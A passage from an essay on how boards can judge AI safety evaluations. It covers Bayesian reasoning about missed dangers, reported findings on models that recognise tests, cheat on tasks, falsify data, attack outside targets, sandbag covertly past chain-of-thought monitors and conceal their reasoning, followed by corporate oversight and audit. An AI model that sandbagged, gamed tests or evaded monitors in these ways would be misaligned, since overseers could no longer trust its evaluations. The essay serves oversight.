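| One clean report, 20% miss rate | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 900 × 0.9 = 810 | 20 / 830 = 2.4% |
| One clean report, 60% miss rate | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 900 × 0.9 = 810 | 60 / 870 = 6.9% |
| Two independent clean reports, 20% miss rate each | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 | 900 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 729 | 4 / 733 = 0.5% |
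| Two clean reports, 20% miss rate each, mostly from a shared cause | 15.3 | 900 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 729 | 15.3 / 744.3 = 2.1% |

If a test has a miss rate of 60 per cent, a clean report gives some reassurance, but the director should remain more than two-thirds as worried as she was before. A second clean report helps a great deal if the two tests go wrong independently.

The last row shows what happens if the two tests don't fail independently. Suppose that 15 percentage points of each test's 20 per cent miss rate come from a cause that affects both tests. Out of 100 dangerous models, both tests then miss the same 15. Each test also independently misses 5 of the remaining 85 (5.9 per cent), so both miss 85 × 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.3, of these. In total, about 15.3 dangerous models get two clean reports, compared with 4 if the tests were fully independent. The second clean report lowers the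 chance that a model is dangerous only from 2.4 to 2.1 per cent.

Goldman proved the general point using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the model is safe, and let X and Y be the two clean reports. After X, the second report supports H only if

P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not H),

that is, only if Y is more likely when the first report is right than when it is wrong. With independent tests the two probabilities are 90 and 20 per cent. With the shared cause they are 90 and 76 per cent, so the second report would probably have been clean either way. A third clean report with the same weakness would actually raise the chance of danger slightly, to 2.2 per cent. By that stage nearly all the dangerous models still in the running are ones that no test of this type can catch, while every safe model has had another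 chance to set off a false alarm.

Larkfield's directors also know that the score fell seven points short of the company's line. Suppose that, among models scoring below the line, half of the dangerous ones and a tenth of the safe ones score within ten points of it. Of the 1,000 models, 10 dangerous ones and 81 safe ones would then score that close to the line, and the chance that Larkfield's model is dangerous would be 10 in 91, or 11 per cent. That is slightly higher than before the test, though different assumptions would give a different figure.

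The answer also depends on how likely danger was before the test. If the chance had been 30 per cent, one clean report from a test with a 20 per cent miss rate would leave it at 8.7 per cent. Directors can roughly estimate the starting chance from earlier models and competitors' results. The miss rate is harder to estimate, because measuring it properly requires models that evaluators already know to be dangerous. Directors should still ask evaluators about it, because a single test that misses 20 per cent of dangerous models leaves less doubt than two independent tests that each miss 60 per cent. With a starting chance of 10 per cent, clean results from those two tests would leave the chance of danger at 4.7 per cent.

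### Why tests miss dangerous abilities

Weak elicitation is the most common cause. A model can score badly because it refused to answer, had poor tools or ran out of time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to report on its testing and safeguards, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about creating biological threats, on points that people usually learn only by doing the work. Astra scored 63 per cent, well below the experts' 80 per cent, which OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. But Astra had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. That is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of them wrong. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so the test doesn't show whether it reaches the threshold.

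OpenAI ran four such tests related to its novice threshold, and Astra exceeded the indicative level on three of them. On the fourth, on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41 per cent, or 45 with refusals counted as correct, against an expert level of 54. OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat Astra as having reached the threshold, though it said that two of the four tests may have become too easy to be informative. Larkfield's board has only one test, and a board that had received only the laboratory protocol result would have heard that Astra was below the expert level.

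Another cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Evaluators look for signs of it in the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI summarises Apollo's findings in the system card. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 51 per cent at Astra's highest setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

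OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested does not explain the whole improvement. It had Astra and Sol redo the last step of about 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees' past work. Its monitoring system flagged 34 actions by Astra and 73 by Sol that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The gap was about as large when OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model's reasoning had mentioned a test. This is useful evidence, but the sample would still include tasks in which a model recognised a test without writing that it had.

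Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulated hacking exercises. Astra often noted in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation. The institute pointed out that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real network. The institute did not yet know how much this had influenced Astra's actions. A director who hears that a model recognised a test should therefore be less sure of the result, whether it was good or bad.

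Cheating can leave evaluators without a usable score at all. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

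| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. Long horizons were hard to measure anyway, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The 11.3-hour figure followed METR's standard method, but a director whose board summary contained only that figure could not have known that another way of counting gave a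 result more than twenty times as large.

METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That seems reasonable for a model that was probably not far ahead of its rivals. But scores from the developer are not independent evidence, so the conclusion deserves less confidence than a successful measurement by METR would.

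Evaluators can sometimes read a model's chain of thought to tell whether it is unable to answer or is holding back. This check is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The UK AI Security Institute also estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

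OpenAI tested what this means for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. When testers told the two models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When testers also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. The models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that Astra can sandbag covertly, not that it does so unprompted. Even so, a drop of 16 points is more than twice the gap between Larkfield's score and its threshold.

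In June, METR found Sol's visible misconduct somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports these faults would probably notice worse ones too. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Astra arrived less than three months later with about half as many serious flags as Sol and a less revealing chain of thought.

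OpenAI attributes the lower count to better training, and some of its evidence doesn't depend on reading the model's chain of thought. In one test, the models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a system outside their assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55 per cent of runs and Astra never did. But OpenAI identified misconduct in the replayed coding tasks by judging the chain of thought, so a model that reveals less there could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags is a poor measure of its size.

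Some experts outside the company expect the check to weaken further. Fortune (2026) reports their concern about looped Transformers, a design used in Astra that passes information through the same parts of a model repeatedly. They fear that other developers will copy the technique and extend it until people can't read models' reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. If the critics are right about what other developers will do, evaluators across the industry would lose this source of evidence at the same time.

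That would be a shared cause, like the one that made the second clean report nearly worthless in the example. Any second evaluator may elicit more of the model's capabilities or count cheating differently, but it can do much less about a model that recognises tests or reveals little of its reasoning, because those problems affect every test of the model.

### What a director can usefully ask

Hardwig was right that laypeople can't referee a technical dispute. But evaluators can describe most of these causes of error in plain words or with a single number, and a director can understand the answer. The following questions ask for that:

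1. *How much did the score rise in the last few days of work, and what would you expect from another month?* This is about weak elicitation. If Larkfield's score was still climbing on the ninth day, 58 per cent was not the model's best.
2. *What is the score if every refusal counts as a correct answer?* Refusals are another form of weak elicitation, and they made a difference of 27 points in one of Astra's tests. If the model is below the line on both counts, refusals are not the problem.
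3. *How often did the model's reasoning mention a test, and were the results different when it didn't?* This is about evaluation awareness. "We didn't look" is a useful answer, because it tells the board that nobody has ruled this cause out.
4. *Did the model cheat, and what would the result be if you had counted the cheating differently?* If the conclusion changes with the method of counting, the board does not have a measurement.
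5. *If the model had underperformed on purpose, would you have noticed?* This is about unreadable reasoning. A good answer describes a trial in which the evaluators told the model to underperform and then counted how often they caught it. That gives the board a measured part of the miss rate, where otherwise it would have to guess.
6. *What do the two tests have in common?* Directors should ask this whenever someone cites a second clean report. The tests may share their questions, their grader, their time limit or the version of the model, and each of these could make both reports wrong together.
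7. *Who on the team would have written a different conclusion, and can we hear from them?* This is about interests and pressure, which Hardwig accepted as grounds for a layperson to withhold trust. It also gives the board the rival expert that a briefing usually lacks.

Larkfield's directors have about half an hour. They should probably begin with the first question, because page 31 already contains part of the answer, and a margin of seven points is small enough that the rest of the answer could change the decision.

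Executives can rehearse their answers to a director's questions. Goldman warned that quick and smooth answers are an unreliable sign of knowledge, because well-coached witnesses give them too. A board that asks the same seven questions before every launch will soon hear prepared answers to all of them. Some of this preparation is useful. If evaluators start counting refusals because they expect a director to ask about them, the evaluation has improved. But executives can also prepare answers that sound right when nobody has done the work to support them.

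Directors can make such answers harder to give. They can ask to see the daily scores themselves and put the same question to an evaluator who didn't help prepare the slides. They can also ask for a prediction, such as the highest score that outside testers will get from the model within three months, and record it in the minutes. None of this would expose a team that lied consistently, and it would do little about a flaw that an honest team had missed. But a team can't rehearse the outcome of a prediction. If Larkfield's evaluators predict 62 per cent and an outside tester gets 71, even directors who know no virology will have good reason to doubt the next report.

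## Relying on executives and staff

Almost everything Larkfield's directors know about the model comes from people who work for the company. The chief executive must answer to investors if the launch is delayed. The head of evaluations reports to an executive who sets her pay, and she and her team own shares that will probably gain value if the launch goes well. These people also know the most about the model, so a director who disregarded everyone with a stake in the launch would have hardly anyone to ask.

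An executive who briefs the board on a decision to release a model may be reporting partly on their own judgement. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that at OpenAI an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the nonprofit's board can still halt the release.

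### False, incomplete and over-summarised reports

Reports from insiders can mislead a board in different ways, and each has a different remedy.

- A **false report** contains an untrue statement. If Larkfield's head of evaluations tells the board that a biologist checked the grading, and nobody did, her report is false whether she lied or a colleague misinformed her.
- An **incomplete report** contains only true statements but leaves out something that could well change the decision. Larkfield's team might have run a second test, on which the model scored above the line, and never mentioned it.
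- An **over-summarised report** comes from people who are hiding nothing but have cut out something the directors need. The slide with the words "Below novice threshold" is an example.

If a report summarises too much, a director can read the longer document behind it. That document may also leave out a test, so she should ask for a list of every test the team ran. To catch a false statement, she needs an account from someone else who was there or a record made at the time.

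The slide would look the same in all three cases, so directors usually find out which kind of report they received only when they learn the facts some other way, as happened at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Some of those directors have since described what the board had heard about safety reviews. Much of their testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI, Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026, and Musk's lawyers used former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The witnesses testified under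 oath, but they were answering questions chosen by lawyers who were trying to win the case.

Several of the disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models and new features before release.

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board got no warning and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this in sworn video testimony shown to a jury, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Toner had not been surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. The directors had no report to rely on. This was bad oversight, but at least it did not give them the false belief that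 someone had reviewed the product for them.

The next allegation is more serious, but the public evidence for it is thinner. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who relied on insiders' accounts. According to that reporting, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Toner's own public statement, quoted in Fortune (2024), is more general. She said that "on multiple occasions" Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If Hagey's sources are right, the board received a false report, although Altman may have believed it.

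Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman had not told the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the use of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI had an unusual structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a business, and Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that she had worried Altman was not forthcoming enough for it to work. Even if everything Altman did tell the board about the committee had been true, directors who didn't know about the test in India would have overestimated how much protection the committee gave.

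**GPT-4 Turbo.** According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman once incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. In an earlier 52-page memo to three fellow directors, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a director, accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive, in what seems to be the same episode. If Murati is right, Altman misinformed an executive and not the board. But directors often rely on a chief technology officer to confirm that a model has passed its reviews, so they could be misinformed too.

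| Episode | Who gives the account | What the board had, if the account is right | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | Toner, in an interview and under oath | No report | Whether anyone at OpenAI thought the board should approve launches |
| GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | Hagey's sources; Toner in general terms | A false report | Whether Altman knew it was false |
| Test in India | Hagey's sources | An incomplete report | When Altman learned of the test |
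| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati under oath; Sutskever, relying on Murati | A false statement to an executive, which could have reached the board through her | What Kwon had actually told Altman |

Even a director who was told truthfully that the committee had approved a feature could not have known from that alone how careful the review had been. By Lopatto's account, Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

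The board also lacked information about Altman's own interests. According to Toner, he had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's $175 million Startup Fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in the company. Altman has said that he did not benefit from the fund. Either way, a board needs to know the interests of the person briefing it to take them into account.

### OpenAI's reply and the outside review

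Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal and oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023). The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI released, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the review itself.

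WilmerHale's findings conflict with Toner's account less than they seem to. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told them about safety reviews without thinking any product was dangerous. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether Altman's statement about the three features was true. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement accurately recounted its reasons, which confirms that the directors thought Altman had not been candid but doesn't settle whether they were right.

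The review would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published the evidence. The company had already rehired Altman when the review began, so a finding that he had lied to the board would have been awkward for the people who commissioned it. This warrants some caution but is not evidence of bias. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

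One weakness in the case against Altman was its reliance on second-hand information, which OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about at length in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He had not asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported that review, but later realised that he had only heard about it second-hand. He said second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but is "an invitation for further investigation". He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but did not know whether anyone had done so. WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

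Murati has since given sworn evidence, so the claim about what Altman told her no longer depends on Sutskever's account. Sutskever's motives were mixed. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he also still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which gave him a reason not to damage the company.

Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them [the directors' discussions] disappear". That fear may have been unfair, but directors who suspect that a chief executive is misleading them can hardly question his subordinates without alerting him. If they don't question anyone, they may dismiss him on hearsay. Checking his statements about safety reviews is much easier if they already do it routinely.

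### Whether a threshold tempts staff to stay below it

An internal report can also be wrong when nobody has misled anyone. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the legal researcher Jonas Schuett (2024) discusses early safety frameworks in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind committed to pausing if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett has a similar worry about capability tests, because the people who develop a model often also evaluate it during training. They want to release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result, "consciously or not".

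Honest evaluators could do this at Larkfield without noticing. Suppose the grader first marked 266 of the model's 400 answers correct, or 66.5 per cent, just above the company's line of 65. The evaluators would naturally check the grading again, and they might find eight answers that the grader had marked too generously, which would lower the score to 258, or 64.5 per cent. All eight corrections could be right, but if the first score had been 64.5 per cent, the evaluators would probably not have searched the answers marked wrong for eight that deserved credit.

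The pressure on staff to shade findings comes mainly from the value of the launch, and they would feel it under any policy, so it isn't a reason for companies to stop attaching consequences to thresholds. If crossing a threshold had no consequences, evaluators would have less reason to shade their findings, but only because the findings would matter less. Schuett wants someone independent to check whether companies keep their commitments, and does not suggest dropping the commitments.

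OpenAI's treatment of Astra is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, because the company placed the model at its highest level for hacking and, as a precaution, above its novice threshold in biology. However, OpenAI responded to these findings by adding safeguards, and still released the model. Staff can more easily report bad news that means some weeks of extra work for their employer than bad news that means losing a product. A board should therefore be most careful with a finding of "not reached" when the opposite finding would have meant cancelling or postponing a launch.

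Larkfield could reduce the temptation by settling the grading rules before anyone sees a score, and by rechecking doubtful answers whether they were marked right or wrong. It could also avoid tying evaluators' bonuses to launch dates, but it can't do much about their shares unless it pays them differently from their colleagues.

### Hearing from staff directly

The simplest way for a board to avoid relying on executives is to talk to the people who did the tests. OpenAI asked Nathan Labenz and other outsiders to test GPT-4 by attacking it before its release. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz describes an encounter with the board in which he noticed that it did not know about GPT-4's jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and had not tried the model. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, the board lacked information that any tester could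 have given it in five minutes and that directors could have understood without technical training.

Larkfield's directors could meet two or three evaluators before every launch, with no executives in the room. Because the meetings would be routine, nobody would need to treat them as a sign of distrust, and no evaluator would have to volunteer as a critic. But executives may find it harder to manage people who regularly talk to the board without them, and an evaluator may exaggerate or use the meeting to pursue a quarrel. Directors who hear something alarming should ask for the record behind it. They should also normally let the executive concerned reply, which OpenAI's old board did not do.

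A director can also require executives to pass on any disagreement along with the report. Anthropic already sends its directors internal criticism along with its risk report. Larkfield could go further and have every evaluator sign a statement that either sets out their objections or confirms that they have none. An executive who wanted to hide a dispute would then have to withhold or alter a signed document, which is much riskier than leaving a point off a slide and harder to explain as a lack of space. However, evaluators who fear for their careers may still sign that they have no objections when they do.

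Some staff will speak only if they can stay anonymous. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors when it concluded the review of Altman's dismissal. California has since required the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports under SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. The channel is for employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules on safety and transparency.

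The company must give the employee a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. An employee in Sutskever's position could therefore take an accusation against the chief executive to the other directors without relying on disappearing emails, if the accusation met the law's conditions.

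Those conditions are fairly narrow. If a Larkfield evaluator thinks the slide is misleading but doesn't believe the model is catastrophically dangerous, she may have no right to use the channel. Anonymity also offers little protection if only five people worked on the test.

Timing is a bigger problem for launch decisions. Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). If the company shares reports only once a quarter, a warning from the week of one launch may not reach the directors until a few weeks before the next. The law sets only a minimum, so Larkfield's board could ask to see any report about an unreleased model within a day.

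### The case for internal audit

All these channels depend on someone deciding to speak, but internal auditors look for problems whether or not anyone has complained. They check a company's risk management and report to the board rather than to the managers they check. Banks and most listed companies use the Three Lines Model. The first line does the work and is responsible for the risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, gives the board an independent opinion on both.

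Schuett argues that AI developers need an internal audit function because directors work part time and rely on information from executives, who may say what they think the board wants to hear. A chief risk officer can tell directors how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate, for example if it rests on a flawed method. He found no sign in public documents that any leading developer had an internal audit function, but noted that companies may have one they don't disclose.

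For an evaluation like Larkfield's, auditors could examine how the company chose which tests to run, and sit in when the evaluators discuss the results, to challenge interpretations that favor a launch. They could interview staff and read documents to see whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only meets its formal requirements. If they had the skills, they could test whether a model can deceive its evaluators. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could go to them. An engineer might trust auditors more than she trusts her managers, and since they work for the company, she could tell them secrets that would be dangerous to publish.

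Schuett says it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal auditor would have changed in OpenAI's crisis, and he advises treating the reports about Altman with caution. But auditors are good at checking claims like the one about the three GPT-4 features. Checking it requires comparing what Altman told the board with the committee's records, not knowing how GPT-4 works. An auditor who did that after every major briefing could have found the discrepancy, if there was one, without accusing anyone.

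Schuett acknowledges three limits. First, auditors cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. Second, senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Third, audits depend on the auditors' skill, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they provide only limited support for his proposal. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and auditing accounts is a much more mature skill than auditing safety evaluations.

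### What auditors would check, and how often

Gomez and colleagues turned the idea into a set of practical choices. The first is what to audit:

| Level of audit | What an auditor might check at Larkfield | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the 400 questions and nine days of preparation brought out the model's real ability | Fast, as models and methods of attack change | High |
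| Surrounding systems | Whether monitoring would detect a customer trying to make a weapon | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the warning on page 31 reached the people who decide | Slowest | Low |

Gomez and colleagues favour covering all three levels over time, although this costs the most. A company starting from nothing should probably begin with governance, which needs the least technical expertise. Within a few weeks, an auditor could trace one past evaluation from the transcripts to the board and list what information was lost at each step. This would show Larkfield's directors whether people who know about a weakness in a test can count on the board hearing about it, though not whether the model is dangerous.

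A company can employ its own auditors or hire an outside firm. Staff auditors are easier to trust with secrets, but an outside firm may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a head of audit inside the company brings in specialists and decides how much each of them may see. That decision is difficult because auditors who can look at the code, the logs and the unreleased model can give a much better opinion, but each person with access could leak or lose something dangerous.

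The company must also decide how often to audit. It has a major release about every 110 days, so an auditor on a yearly plan would miss about two launches out of three. More frequent audits would cover more launches but take time from the safety staff whose work they are meant to improve. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies. At Larkfield this could mean a short check of the evaluation before each launch and a yearly review of how the board gets its information.

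Gomez and colleagues explain that developers that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must already, under its eighth commitment, define, assign and document who is responsible for assessing how well they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models). They must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for overseeing those risks. The Code does not require an internal audit department and leaves companies considerable freedom in how they organise the work.

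If Larkfield signed the Code, its directors should expect a report on whether the company's evaluation process works, as well as the results for each model. The value of this report would depend largely on who wrote it. An assessor whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive has much the same incentives as the evaluators. The directors could insist that they alone appoint, pay and dismiss the head of internal audit, and that they meet this person without the chief executive present.

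## Relying on a safety committee of the board

A whole board is unlikely to spend the time needed to question evaluators, read long reports and supervise auditors, so Larkfield's directors might hand the work to a few of them. Suppose they form a safety committee of three directors: a professor of machine learning, a retired judge and the former head of a hospital. The three will study the 40-page report, question anyone they like, and tell the other directors what they think before the launch.

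A board that relies on a safety committee delegates part of its work to some of its members but stays responsible for overseeing the company. Delaware law lets a board give a committee nearly all of its powers or just the power to advise, so an outsider learns little from knowing only that a safety committee exists.

The committee's contribution depends on its expertise, information and authority. Its members need enough expertise to judge what the evaluators tell them. They also need information about the model and the tests, including anything the executives would not have chosen to mention, and the authority to delay or stop a release without first persuading the chief executive or the rest of the board.

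Expertise, access to the detailed findings, and the power to stop a launch are each of little use alone. If the professor on the committee sees only a slide that reads "Below novice threshold", she can't apply her expertise. If the judge reads page 31 of the report but the committee can only advise, he still has to persuade the rest of the board. A committee that can stop the launch has no reason to do so if it doesn't know what is on page 31.

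### What the other directors can rely on

Section 141(e) lets directors rely in good faith on committees of the board, so Larkfield's other directors don't have to repeat the safety committee's work. The committee must have done some work, however, because *Van Gorkom* requires a report to have a sound basis. The committee's three members can't gain protection by relying on their own report. Their protection depends on what the evaluators gave them and whether they relied on it in good faith.

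The evidence raises a harder problem than the law. Suppose the committee hears the same briefing as everyone else and then reports that it is satisfied. In the earlier example, 830 of 1,000 models got a clean report, and 20 of those reports were wrong. The effect of the committee's endorsement depends on how it reached it:

| What the committee did | Dangerous models endorsed | Safe models endorsed | Chance that an endorsed model is dangerous |
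|---|---|---|---|
| Heard the briefing and agreed | 20 | 810 | 20 / 830 = 2.4% |
| Questioned the evaluators closely | 10 | 729 | 10 / 739 = 1.4% |
| Commissioned a second, independent test | 4 | 729 | 4 / 733 = 0.5% |

The middle row assumes that questioning exposes half of the wrong reports and also makes the committee object to a tenth of the correct ones. The last row uses the error rates from the earlier example. These numbers are also invented, but the first row doesn't depend on them, because a committee that agrees with every clean report gives the other directors no new information.

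A safety committee may even leave the other directors worse off, because it gives them all an excuse not to read the report. Without the committee, one of them might have read as far as page 31.

The other directors can find out roughly which row they are in without understanding the test. They can ask the committee whom it spoke to without executives present, which documents it read that the board has not seen, and what it asked for and didn't get. If the committee only met the head of evaluations for twenty minutes with the chief executive in the room, its report repeats what management has already told the board.

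### How OpenAI's committee took shape

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the previous board dismissed Sam Altman and the company reinstated him. Altman was one of four directors on the committee. According to OpenAI (2024), five senior employees also joined: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards.

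This committee must have been well informed, because it included the people in charge of the safety work. But it could hardly check the chief executive while he and five of his employees were members.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee while Altman was still a member. OpenAI said his research covered the robustness of machine learning systems and automated ways of evaluating it. In September 2024, Kolter became chair and Altman left (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). The four members OpenAI then named were all outside directors.

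The committee thus became more independent but lost its best source of information. It now depended mainly on briefings from company leadership. OpenAI also promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This could make up for the loss if the committee chooses the representatives, but would be much less useful if the executives choose them.

The committee's authority grew at the same time. It would approve a new safety framework with criteria for launches, and it could, "along with the full board", delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. That wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the power as the committee's own.

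### The terms agreed with two attorneys general

In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and in Delaware the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Both agreed not to object to the reorganisation, subject to conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) set out the conditions in a signed memorandum, and the Delaware Department of Justice announced them in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

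Under both sets of terms, the committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the company it oversees, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. The committee can order extra safeguards or stop a release altogether, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release".

The last condition lets the committee halt a model even when it is below the thresholds. Members therefore have to judge not only whether the evaluators measured it correctly but also whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

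In the memorandum, OpenAI describes this as a power the committee already had. The agreement may therefore have changed little about the power except to make it harder for OpenAI to take away. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes go to a San Francisco court.

The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, because a model can't be released until the members say yes. With only a power to halt, a busy or badly informed committee could let a model through by not acting. OpenAI has not published the contract, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by legal and advocacy groups critical of the reorganisation. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly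 how it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

Directors of the committee and the company may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule is much stricter than the balancing the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation's directors. If Larkfield had the same rule, its directors would have to ignore the sales they might lose to the competitor. The chief executive could still argue that humanity is better off if a careful company stays ahead of a careless one. That argument may sometimes be right, but the chief executive could make it before every launch, and directors will find it hard to tell whether it is sincere or just convenient.

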